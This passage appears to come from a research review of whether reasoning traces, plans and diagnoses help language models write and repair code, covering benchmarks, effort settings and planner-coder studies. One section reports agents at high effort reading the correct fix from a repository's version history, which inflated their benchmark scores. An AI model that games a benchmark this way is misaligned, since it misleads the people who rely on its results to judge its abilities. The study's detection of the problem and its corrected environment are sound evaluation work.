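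Who wrote the rationale matters more than any of this for interpreting the gains. In the original self-planning method, a model wrote its own plan, but here GPT-5-Mini wrote all the plans and outlines, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gains may therefore come from reasoning before coding, or from a stronger model's knowledge of the right algorithm. With R1's traces, its HumanEval score rose from 68.3% to 95.7%, the same as GPT-5's score with no rationale. R1's traces often contain code, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have copied many of the solutions.

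If the help consists largely of a stronger model's knowledge, it should shrink as the receiving model catches up with the model that wrote the reasoning, and it did. On the multilingual benchmark, R1's traces raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 55.2% to 76.6% but lowered GPT-5's from 85.5% to 83.3%. Plans and outlines from GPT-5-Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, also lowered GPT-5's score slightly.

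Jin and colleagues tested directly whether it matters which model writes the outline, keeping the format the same. Outlines from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model lowered the six coding models' scores by an average of 2.8 points compared with no outline, while GPT-5-Mini's outlines raised them by 4.7. The small model's outlines were also shorter, at about 150 tokens against 380, so quality may not explain the whole difference. But the result agrees with the earlier self-planning experiment, in which a smaller Codex model did worse with its own plans and much better with a larger model's.

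The average score fell by two points under the bare instruction, the only condition in which each model wrote its own rationale. The instruction helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo by about one point each, judging by their individual scores, although the study's table of results swaps their direct and instructed averages. Most of the loss comes from the two Qwen3 models, which have 30 and 480 billion parameters. Both dropped from 31.8% to 14.2% on BigCodeBench, and both scored exactly 85.98% on HumanEval. Identical scores from models of such different sizes may reflect a problem with the format of their answers rather than with their reasoning.

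A model given a rationale also has to turn it into working code. Jin and colleagues gave pairs of related models the same outlines on four benchmarks and found 174 cases in which only one of the two succeeded. The larger model succeeded in about two thirds of them. Most failures involved types or boundaries, such as writing past the end of a list. In 37 cases the rationale was sound but the code did not implement it. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used a function from Python's `math` module to simplify fractions without importing the module, while the 7B version included the import.

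### What the information measure can explain

Jin and colleagues interpret their results with conditional mutual information, *I(Y; C | X)*, the amount, in bits, by which a rationale reduces uncertainty about the program. Suppose someone reads the description of the list function, which returns the second-largest distinct value, and thinks two programs are equally likely to be correct, one that removes duplicates and one that doesn't. The reader's uncertainty is one bit. The plan "Remove duplicate values" leaves only the first program, so it supplies one bit. The plan "Find the second-largest value" supplies nothing, because both programs fit it.

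This is a reason to expect rationales to help more on hard tasks, where the description leaves more uncertainty to remove. It also suggests comparing rationales by information per token, *I/L*, where *L* is the rationale's length in tokens. Jin and colleagues add an upper limit of *L* log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits per rationale, where *V* is the vocabulary size. This limit is very loose, since with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 200-token plan could in principle carry over 3,400 bits, more than enough to spell out a short program.

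Jin and colleagues did not measure any of these quantities. Doing so would require the probabilities of all the correct programs with and without each rationale. They used pass@1 and token counts as stand-ins, and they describe the information analysis as "conceptual".

Conditional mutual information also doesn't capture the harm that bad rationales cause. Averaged over rationales, it can never be negative, because an ideal reader would ignore useless text. A language model may instead follow the text and write a worse program. An ideal reader who already knew how to program would also gain nothing from a good plan written from the same task description alone. Such a plan helps a real model because the model no longer has to work out the steps itself, and perhaps get them wrong. Pass@1 depends on how well the model works out those steps and follows the text, and conditional mutual information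 measures neither.

### When reasoning lowers the score

A bare instruction to think step by step can be especially harmful to small models. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Think Less, Code Better* by placing the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" above each problem. On HumanEval, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which had further training in following requests, fell from 64.6% to 49.4%. The base version, which had only learned to continue text, improved from 9.8% to 23.2%. The harm disappeared in larger instruction-tuned models. The 7B version lost 0.6 points and the 14B version gained 2.4, and neither change was significant. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed no significant effect in either version.

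Ghoshal and colleagues attribute about a third of the loss to a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The comment lengthened the instruction-tuned model's answers from an average of 227 tokens to 339, and the share that hit the limit before finishing the code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those answers failed. The success rate also fell among answers that fitted within the limit, from 66.7% to 52.3%, so the comment seems to have made the code itself worse.

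The base model's gain may have little to do with reasoning. The comment made its answers shorter, and more of them reached a complete program. The team also tried 11 other openings, including no comment, on half of the HumanEval problems. With no comment, the base model solved 4.9%. "Think step by step" raised this to 15.9%, but "# Use type hints throughout", which doesn't ask for any reasoning, raised it to 22.0%. A base model merely continues text, so almost any comment may make it more likely to write a complete program.

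Reasoning models can also fail by never reaching the answer. Twist and colleagues gave their seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a limit of 32,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. They call it *overflow* when a model uses all of these tokens on its trace. This happened in more than half of the attempts for several combinations of model and benchmark. Overflow was rare on simple functions for most models and common on contest problems. It became less frequent as the Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Some models also overflowed often when predicting a function's input, a task whose answer takes only a few tokens, so having to write a long program is not the only cause.

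In 94% of overflows, the trace had fallen into a loop, which the researchers defined as a stretch of at least 2,000 characters in which the same text occurs at least three times in a row. Among traces of more than 16,000 tokens that did lead to an answer, almost none contained such a loop. An overflow counts as a failure even if the trace includes a correct solution, so turning reasoning off can raise a model's score simply by ensuring that it answers.

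Overflow is partly avoidable. Twist and colleagues cut traces off after a fixed number of tokens by inserting the end-of-trace marker, and NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B scored almost 20 points higher on average than in its normal reasoning mode. They chose the best cut-off for each model after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might gain less. One model, OpenReason-7B, did best with no trace at all. Asking for shorter reasoning was less reliable. A prompt to consider only a few key concerns cut Qwen3-8B's overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy. But that prompt and a request to be concise lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points for Qwen3-32B, which had seldom overflowed without them.

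### Reasoning after a failed attempt

A rationale's value changes when a model can run its code and try again. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues studied this in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025), using contest problems, several Llama 3 models and GPT-4o. None of the models was trained to write long reasoning traces. The researchers combined eight prompts for reasoning before the code, such as explaining the sample inputs and outputs, with six instructions about the code itself, such as using helper functions.

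The effect of a reasoning prompt on pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, depended on the model. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o's score from 17.0% to 25.5% but lowered Llama 3.1 405B's from 27.8% to 25.1%. Some prompts led models to propose brute-force solutions that were too slow to pass. Gains were largest on hard problems and when the model had many attempts. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best combination of prompts raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 48.9% to 54.1%, while pass@1 fell from 16.7% to 16.1%. The researchers selected the prompts on the same test problems, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

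Zheng and colleagues compared retries with independent attempts by allowing the model three programs per problem. They chose one to submit based on its results on the public tests, and also checked it against hidden tests.

| Method, three programs per problem | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 27.6% | 32.9% |
| Independent attempts with reasoning | 29.0% | 31.8% |
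| Retries with test feedback | 23.1% | 35.4% |
| Retries with test feedback and reasoning | 31.5% | 40.1% |

GPT-4o performed worse with test feedback alone than when it started afresh on each attempt. Models that received detailed feedback tended to make small changes to their previous program, which helps with a simple bug but not with the wrong algorithm. Reasoning was most useful between attempts. The Llama 3.1 models did best when they wrote the first program without a rationale and reasoned only if it failed. One reasoning step before the code gave the largest improvement, and two or three steps gave the same improvement or less.

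The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the model's own successful attempts, after deleting the prompts that had asked for reasoning. When sampling was more random, the fine-tuned model solved 29.7% of problems in three attempts with feedback, compared with 27.7% for the original model with the prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote more explanatory text without being asked, so leaving out a reasoning prompt no longer ensured that it answered without reasoning.

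### Effort settings and whole repositories

Many recent models have an effort setting instead of an on/off switch for reasoning. It controls how much the model reasons, and often how many actions it takes as an agent. Raising it can help considerably on repository tasks, in which a model must find and fix a problem in a large existing codebase. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for such tasks, reported in December 2025 that high effort nearly doubled the share of issues that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B resolved.

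Later results for stronger models are more mixed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, at their various effort levels. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, every model failed some tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. The researchers ran each agent task only once per level. In a separate check with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict, so they don't prove that more reasoning caused the failures.

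The effect on cost was much clearer. On repository tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, its average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. The number of calls to the model almost doubled, and each call processed a longer history. But turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna could solve both with no reasoning and at low effort, it cost more than four times as much without reasoning and needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. An agent can evidently replace some of its reasoning with additional actions, so turning reasoning on or off changes the agent's actions as well as its trace.

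Higher effort also gave models more chances to look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment included each project's version history, which could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models did worse at their highest effort level in the corrected environment. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on such benchmarks may therefore come from finding existing solutions.

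A flat result can also be misleading when the model already has full marks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five effort levels on two projects to revive old software, so more reasoning could not have raised its scores. One project initially appeared to leave room for improvement because 29 of 31 operations passed, but faults in the researchers' checks had caused the two failures.

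Across all the models and benchmarks that Sun and colleagues tested, starting at the lowest reasoning effort and raising it only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that Llama models should reason after a failure. Both approaches depend on a reliable way to detect failures.

The content of an agent's reasoning may matter as well as the amount. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 7,955 attempts by agents to fix problems in repositories, looking for reasoning about how particular code would behave when run, such as which values a variable would take. Agents resolved the issue in 69.84% of attempts whose records contained such reasoning and 50.81% of the rest. The attempts came from different models and agent systems, so better agents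 may just reason this way more often. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because agents reasoned this way slightly more often on harder issues.

Liu and colleagues then built DeskCheck, an agent that makes the model trace code by hand at every stage. The model follows possible execution paths to find the fault, simulates its patch, compares the patch with each requirement, and works out expected outputs before writing tests. On 731 SWE-bench-Pro tasks, DeskCheck improved the resolution rate by 6.29% to 10.53% over mini-SWE-Agent, a widely used simple agent, with the same underlying models. Token use rose by only 7.6% on average, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the improvement. But DeskCheck also maps which functions call which and gives the model paths from that map, which could have helped independently of the reasoning.

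## Whether the code depends on what the rationale says

When a rationale improves a program, the gain could come from the extra tokens rather than from the rationale's content. To show that the content helps, researchers need to compare conditions that all include a rationale and differ only in its content.

### Three rationales of the same length

For the list function, which returns the second-largest distinct value or `None`, such a comparison could use three rationales of 25 words each. One is correct:

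> Remove repeated values first. Then sort what is left and return the second value from the end, or None if fewer than two values remain.

Another is subtly wrong. It checks the length before removing repeats, so a program that follows it crashes on `[5, 5]`:

> Return None if xs has fewer than two values. Otherwise, remove repeated values, sort what is left and return the second value from the end.

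The last is true but irrelevant:

A Python list can hold values of any type. Its items keep their order, and a program can add new ones at any time.

The possible explanations of how rationales work predict different scores, compared with having no rationale:

| If the model... | Correct | Subtly wrong | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the rationale | No change | No change | No change |
| benefits from extra computation | Better | Better | Better |
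| uses it to divide up the task | Better | Mostly better | No change |
| uses it as a first draft | Better | Worse | No change |

The subtly wrong rationale distinguishes the last two cases. It lists the right subtasks but gets a condition wrong. A model that only needs help dividing up the task could correct the condition while writing the code, whereas a model that treats the rationale as a draft would copy the mistake.

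The test would need many tasks, because a result on one familiar function would show little. The rows of dots and the padding described earlier roughly approximate the irrelevant rationale, and neither helped much. Most research on rationale content instead compares better rationales with worse ones.

### Sound rationales and working programs

*Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,023 rationales and the programs that followed them. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) each wrote 230 Python functions from open-source projects and attempted 111 feature requests for existing codebases. Of the programs, 210 passed their tests and 813 failed.

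Four experienced programmers examined 262 of the failures and listed the types of fault they found in the rationales. Four students then applied the list to the other 551, with two students judging each rationale. The judges traced 53.6% of the problems to the task description. For example, one task asked for code to check whether an optional module was available but didn't name the module. The model used a placeholder name, and the program failed.

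The judges traced another 40.1% to the model's own reasoning. Most of these rationales missed something the task only implied, such as an edge case or an error the program should handle. About a third contradicted or left out something the task stated. Only a few had redundant steps or steps in the wrong order.

The study's counts for all 1,023 cases add up as follows:

| Verdict on the rationale | Program passed | Program failed | Share that passed |
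|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 185 | 56 | 77% |
| Flawed | 25 | 757 | 3% |

11.9% of the working programs came with a flawed rationale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models drew on their own knowledge to correct the errors while coding. But some faults on the list, such as a redundant step, would not break a program that followed the rationale exactly.

In the other direction, 23% of the sound rationales were followed by a program that failed. The study gives this figure as 18.5%, which doesn't match its own counts. Most of these failures were on new features, where 44 of 59 sound rationales were followed by failing code, compared with 12 of 182 for single functions. Zhang and colleagues mainly blame models for departing from their own steps. New features also often require coordinated changes in several places, so the code can still go wrong when the rationale has the right approach.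 In debugging, too, a correct diagnosis can precede a failed patch.

### Why the association does not prove a cause

The gap between 77% and 3% makes it tempting to conclude that the rationale's content decides whether the code works. The argument would run as follows:

1. Programs pass more often after sound rationales than after flawed ones.
2. The soundness of the rationale causes the difference.
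3. Correcting a flawed rationale would therefore have made its program more likely to pass.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because an easy task makes both a sound rationale and a correct program more likely. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On each easy task, it has a 90% chance of writing a sound rationale and a 90% chance of writing a correct program. On each hard task, both chances are 10%. Suppose also that the model ignores its rationales, so the two outcomes are independent within each group.

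The model will write about 100 sound rationales, 90 of them on easy tasks. Of the programs that follow them, 82 will pass (81 on easy tasks and 1 on a hard one). Of the programs that follow the 100 flawed rationales, only 18 will pass (9 on easy tasks and 9 on hard ones). Sound rationales therefore appear to raise the pass rate by 64 percentage points, even though no program depends on its rationale.

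Unclear tasks can mislead in the same way. If the description doesn't name the module, neither the rationale nor the code can reliably name it. Zhang and colleagues attributed more than half of the problems they counted to gaps and ambiguities in the task.

Hindsight may have widened the gap further, because the people judging the failures could see the reference solution and the error messages and were looking for a fault. For all 230 of R1's single functions, the rationale was judged sound when the program passed its tests and flawed when it failed.

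*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) found a much weaker association. Twenty-one graduate students rated 600 rationales by six reasoning models on 100 BigCodeBench tasks, with three raters for each rationale. The models had been asked to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, about six per task, so these were not raw traces. According to the study, the raters' files contained the tasks and the steps, with no mention of test results.

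The raters found 44.5% of the rationales incomplete, and 32.2% did not address an edge case. More complete rationales went with fewer failures, but the rank correlation was only −0.10 on ordinary tasks and −0.22 on the 14 hard ones, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A program can handle a case that its rationale leaves out, which would weaken the correlation. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so hindsight may explain only part of the difference between their results.

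The same objection applies to other findings about the content of traces. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* reports that correct code was more common when the trace contained unit tests or a complete draft. But tests and drafts may also be easier to write for a task the model can already solve.

### One coder, many planners

A better test changes only the rationale and keeps the tasks and the coding model the same. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* by dividing the work between two models. A planner wrote a numbered plan, and a coder wrote the program from the task and the plan. The researchers told planners not to include code, pseudocode or alternative solutions. Each planner wrote three plans per task, and every coder paired with it received the same three.

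The tasks were 175 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 functions from a newer benchmark, Code2Bench. The models ranged from Ministral-3-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers turned off reasoning modes where models had a switch for them. With Qwen3-4B as the coder, the pass@1 scores were:

| Planner | LiveCodeBench | Code2Bench |
|---|---|---|
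| None | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-4B itself | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.7% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 50.1% | 34.6% |

Every row covers the same tasks, so these differences can't come from some rows having easier ones. Merely having a plan can't explain them either, since plans from the smallest models made the results worse.

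Stronger coders also followed bad plans. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems without a plan, 50.9% with plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B, and 71.0% with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol. If it had ignored the plans, all three scores would have been about the same.

Models generally had no advantage when coding from their own plans. When Wang and colleagues paired planners with different coders of similar strength, the coder did at least as well as it did with its own plans in 27 of 44 pairs. In nine of their ten comparisons between groups of planners, one planner was best for every coder. The quality of a plan therefore depended mostly on its text, which other models could use.

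One contest problem shows that a model can write a sound plan and still fail to code it. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest elements over all subsequences of up to *k* elements. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Ministral-3-8B could solve it alone. Qwen3-8B's plan was to sort the array and count how often each element would be the smallest or largest, which avoids listing every subsequence. Qwen3-8B failed to turn this plan into working code, but Ministral-3-8B succeeded. Ministral-3-8B's own plan used a different method, and neither model produced a correct program from it.

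Even with a good plan, the result depends on how capable the coding model is. With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Ministral models solved 40.2% of LiveCodeBench problems at 3 billion parameters and 56.6% at 14 billion. Gemma-3-4B solved only 26.1% with the same plans. It solved 28.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans, a difference of only about three problems.

Wang and colleagues also trained three small coders on a million ordinary programming examples, then gave them the same plans as before. Training improved the coders' scores without a plan in five of six combinations of coder and benchmark. In those five, it also improved 19 of 20 results with plans and left the other unchanged. The coders could therefore learn to make better use of a planner's plans without training with that planner. Some gains were smaller with a plan, however. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gained 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench without a plan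 and 1.5 to 3.1 points with one, perhaps because the plans already supplied some of what it had learned.

These experiments are good evidence that code depends on the content of a supplied plan, but they don't show which part of the content matters. The planners differed in more than accuracy, and the study did not compare plans of equal length or include irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6-Sol could solve about two thirds of the LiveCodeBench problems without a plan, so its plans probably often included the right algorithm. The rationales supplied in Jin and colleagues' experiments may have done so too.

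### Training a planner on its effect

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, made a rationale's effect on another model part of the training reward. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner to write short reasoning traces. A second model, the executor, writes the program from the task and the trace, and its weights never change. For each trace, the researchers estimate the uplift *u*, the change in the executor's success rate when it receives the trace:

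$$u = \hat{p}(\text{with the trace}) - \hat{p}(\text{without it})$$

They use three attempts for each estimate. The planner's reward is then

$$R = 0.5 \cdot \text{pass} + 0.5 \cdot q \cdot u$$

where *pass* is 1 if the executor's program works and 0 if not, and *q* is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a separate reward model. Suppose the executor solves a task in one of three attempts without a trace and in all three with it. The uplift is 0.67, so a trace with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the program passes. If the trace instead leads all three attempts to fail, the uplift is −0.33. With the same quality score and a failing program, the reward is −0.15. A trace that reads well but misleads the executor can therefore cost the planner.

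To train the reward model, Han and colleagues collected sound traces for 3,000 programming problems and 3,000 mathematics problems. They then had a language model make small changes to introduce errors. For code, there were seven types, shown here with invented examples for the list function:

| Injected error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | Sort the list and take the second item from the end, repeats included |
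| Missing edge case | Leave out the check for fewer than two distinct values |
| Off-by-one error | Take the third value from the end |
| Incorrect invariant (a condition that should hold throughout a loop) | Assume that `second` always holds the previous item |
| Impractical running time | Try every possible ordering of the list |
| Vague pseudo-solution | "Process the list to find the required value" |
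| Irrelevant explanation | Describe how Python stores lists |

These flawed traces were used here to teach the reward model to tell sound reasoning from flawed, but they would also suit the three-way comparison at the start of this section. Some researchers have also trained student models on corrupted traces, which tests something else.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both planner and executor, the untrained planner's traces led to an average pass@1 of 50.5% on four code benchmarks. Rewarding the planner only for passing programs raised this to 52.3%, and the full reward raised it to 54.9%. The executor and tasks stayed the same, so the improvement must have come through the traces. Near the end of training, traces averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with the pass-only reward, so longer text does not explain the full reward's higher score.

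One HumanEval task asks for the number of vowels in a word, counting *y* only when it ends the word. The untrained planner's trace left out the rule about *y*. The planner rewarded only for passing programs listed *y* as an ordinary vowel and added a separate rule for it, which could make the program count it twice. The TraceLift planner treated *y* only as a special case.

Rewarding traces for looking good was less useful, so a rationale's plausibility can be a poor guide to its usefulness. When Han and colleagues removed the uplift from the formula but kept the quality score, the average was 51.6%, slightly below the result of rewarding only passing programs. They also replaced the trained reward model with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 traces.

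### When the model writes its own rationale

Most of this evidence concerns text that one model writes and another reads. A model's own plan may help less, because it contains only knowledge the model already has. In Wang and colleagues' tables, 13 models working from their own plans on two benchmarks scored lower than with no plan in 17 of 26 cases. But the plans may still have affected the code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.1% on LiveCodeBench with no plan, 56.6% with its own plans and 73.0% with GPT-5.6-Sol's.

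Researchers have also tried to change models' own rationales. Xue and colleagues asked models to repeat tasks they had solved, but with fewer reasoning steps. The models often still succeeded on ordinary tasks with 10% to 30% fewer steps, but most began to fail on hard tasks after a cut of only 10%. In one case, a model cut its steps from seven to four, leaving out reading the input file and writing the output file, and its solution failed.

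That example is consistent with the code following the rationale, but the experiment doesn't isolate the rationale's effect. The models wrote new rationales and new programs each time, and some programs might have failed even if the run had been repeated unchanged. The results for hard tasks also rest on only two to five solved problems per model.

Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite, asking models to correct rationales whose programs had failed because of faulty reasoning. Even when the models received a detailed description of the error, pass@1 rose from zero to no more than 7.4%. If the content of the rationale mattered, a successful correction should have helped more. But the study judged corrections only by whether the new code passed, so many of the revised rationales may still have been wrong.

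Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, looked for the places where the step from rationale to code is most delicate. They had models write pseudocode before the program and disturbed the task descriptions with typing errors, odd capitals, synonyms and back-translation. They then recorded where each model first became markedly uncertain about its next token, in relation to three points they call anchors:

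- the switch from pseudocode to code
- the first mention in the pseudocode of a name that the code later uses at least twice
- the first structural keyword in the code, such as `def`, `for` or `if`

When models wrote pseudocode, the first spike in uncertainty tended to fall near the start of the code or its first structural keyword. These are often only a few tokens apart, because a program usually begins with `def` or soon reaches it. Without pseudocode, most spikes came in the first tenth of the output. This suggests that the pseudocode leaves some decisions open until the model starts coding, but it doesn't show that those decisions determine whether the program works. The disturbances sometimes made the pseudocode longer, shorter or inconsistent, but these changes were only weakly associated with success or failure (0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1).

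In one of the study's examples, a function has to order tasks by their start and processing times. Given the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used a priority queue in both its pseudocode and its code. After the researchers changed some capital letters in the description, the model simulated the passage of time in both instead. The new description could have changed the pseudocode and the code separately, so Liu, Song and colleagues treat the anchors as reference points and not as causes. Testing whether the code follows the pseudocode would require editing only the pseudocode and leaving the description unchanged.

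## From a correct diagnosis to a correct repair

When a program fails its tests, a repair model has to work out why and then change the code accordingly. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that models' poor explanations of their own bugs limited how many they could fix. Wong and colleagues later reported that small models often wrote failing code even after a good explanation.

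Both studies used the repair loop from the background section, in which a model reads the error message, writes a rationale and then writes new code. Here the rationale is a diagnosis that explains the failure and usually proposes a change.

The loop can fail between error and diagnosis or between diagnosis and patch. When the list function fails on `[5, 5, 3]`, a model might wrongly attribute the failure to the sort order. Even if it correctly identifies the repeated values as the cause, it could still omit the length check from the patch. In a language the model handles less well, the patch might not even compile.

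If *D* stands for a correct diagnosis, the chance of a working repair is

$$P(\text{repair}) = P(D) \cdot P(\text{repair} \mid D) + P(\text{not } D) \cdot P(\text{repair} \mid \text{not } D)$$

Better diagnoses raise *P(D)*. They achieve little if *P(repair | D)*, the success rate after a correct diagnosis, is low.

### How much a better diagnosis helps

Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta, on tasks from HumanEval and on interview and contest problems from APPS. Because each repair requires an extra call to the model, they compared repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. On APPS, ten first drafts with one repair each gave GPT-4 a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each did slightly worse than 22 fresh programs. Repair seems to work best when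 one of the drafts is already close to a solution.

To test whether diagnosis was the problem, the researchers had a stronger model write the explanation and a weaker one write the code. Every pairing did better than the weaker model repairing its own programs, and better than fresh attempts. The researchers then asked 16 people to explain why 40 of GPT-4's programs failed, with two people for each program. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation, and 25 from each of two explanations it wrote itself.

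| APPS difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only two of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying solutions. On a quick reading, the researchers found 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations clearly inaccurate, and seven of the human ones. That difference could account for nearly the whole gain. Assuming no inaccurate explanation led to a working repair, GPT-4 succeeded after about 56% of its own accurate explanations and 58% of the accurate human ones. These are upper limits, because any success after an inaccurate explanation would lower them. So more than 40% of repairs failed even after an explanation that looked right.

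Later models are better at the whole cycle of diagnosis and repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models, including one with only eight billion parameters, up to four rounds of repair. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The scores could not fall, since a solved problem stayed solved, and the error messages came from the same tests used for scoring. The results by error type are more informative. Models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the message includes the undefined name, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but returns the wrong value, leaving much more of the diagnosis to the model. Asking for chain-of-thought reasoning before the fix increased the gain from repair by up to 5.5 points over a minimal prompt.

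Farzandway and Ghassemi (2025), in *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models*, tried to improve the diagnosis by giving the model more evidence. They used 3,902 faulty C programs from programming contests. In each round, the model analyses the error, reviews its earlier attempts, proposes a cause and writes a patch, which the software then tests. The prompt also lists suspicious lines, ranked by a formula that compares how many failing and passing tests run each line:

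$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F \cdot (f + p)}}$$

Here *F* is the total number of failing tests, and *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. A line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs scores 1.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B repaired 29.0% of the programs when given only the code, 36.8% when also given test results, and 41.1% when the suspicious lines were added. Stepwise reasoning over several rounds raised this to 44.9%, but the other conditions allowed only one query, so the last 3.8 points may come from extra attempts rather than reasoning. GPT-4 with a chain-of-thought prompt repaired 41.3%, but this result differs from Llama's in both model and method. Many of the remaining failures were patches that did not compile, which is a code-writing problem that can occur even when the diagnosis is correct.

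### Good rationales followed by failing code

Wong and colleagues designed their study around this second link. They compared three languages common in training data (Python, JavaScript and Java) with three low-resource languages (Perl, Go and Swift). GPT-3.5-Turbo was the teacher, and the students were three 7-billion-parameter models.

The study had two arms. In one, the teacher wrote a rationale diagnosing each failure, and a student that had not been fine-tuned received it in its prompt and wrote the code. In the other, a student fine-tuned on the sets of about 400 teacher repairs mentioned earlier wrote both the rationale and the code. The table shows HumanEval results for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct before repair and after four rounds, with about 160 problems per language.

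| Language | Pass@1 before repair | Supplied rationale | Fine-tuned student | Syntax errors before repair | Supplied rationale | Fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perl | 22.0% | 36.0% | 43.9% | 14.5 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Go | 20.3% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 44.7 | 48.7 | 26.6 |
| Swift | 17.5% | 36.8% | 42.8% | 81.0 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Python | 34.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| JavaScript | 34.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 9.1 | 27.6 | 9.0 |
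| Java | 30.6% | 46.4% | 45.7% | 39.6 | 37.0 | 41.2 |

Supplying rationales and fine-tuning both helped in every language. Fine-tuning had an advantage of four to eight points in the low-resource languages and almost none in the others. It also left fewer syntax errors in Perl, Go and Swift. With supplied rationales, syntax errors in Perl increased because the student models introduced new ones while trying to follow the advice. Across HumanEval and a second benchmark, MBXP, the low-resource languages ended with an average of 30.9 syntax errors with supplied rationales and 16.9 after fine-tuning. The other languages averaged 20.2 and 15.3, respectively.

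Wong and colleagues conclude that a student needs to know the language before it can use good advice. Their Perl example shows what they mean. A function should remove all vowels from a text but misses capital letters. The teacher correctly advised adding the `i` flag, which makes the search ignore case, and the student put the flag in the wrong place:

```perl
$text =~ s/[aeiou]//g;     # first attempt
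$text =~ s/[aeiou]/i//g;   # the student's repair
$text =~ s/[aeiou]//gi;    # a correct repair
```

The split between common and rare languages is less clear than it appears from these results. With Mistral-7B as the student, fine-tuning beat supplied rationales by 5.4 points in JavaScript but by only about one point in Go and Swift. Perl is the only language where the advantage is large for all three students on both benchmarks.

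To measure the second link directly, the researchers had GPT-4 judge the rationales from the first round of repair on HumanEval. In the low-resource languages, the results for supplied rationales were:

| GPT-4's verdict | Code passed | Code failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9.5% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Bad | 0.5% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Total | 10.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

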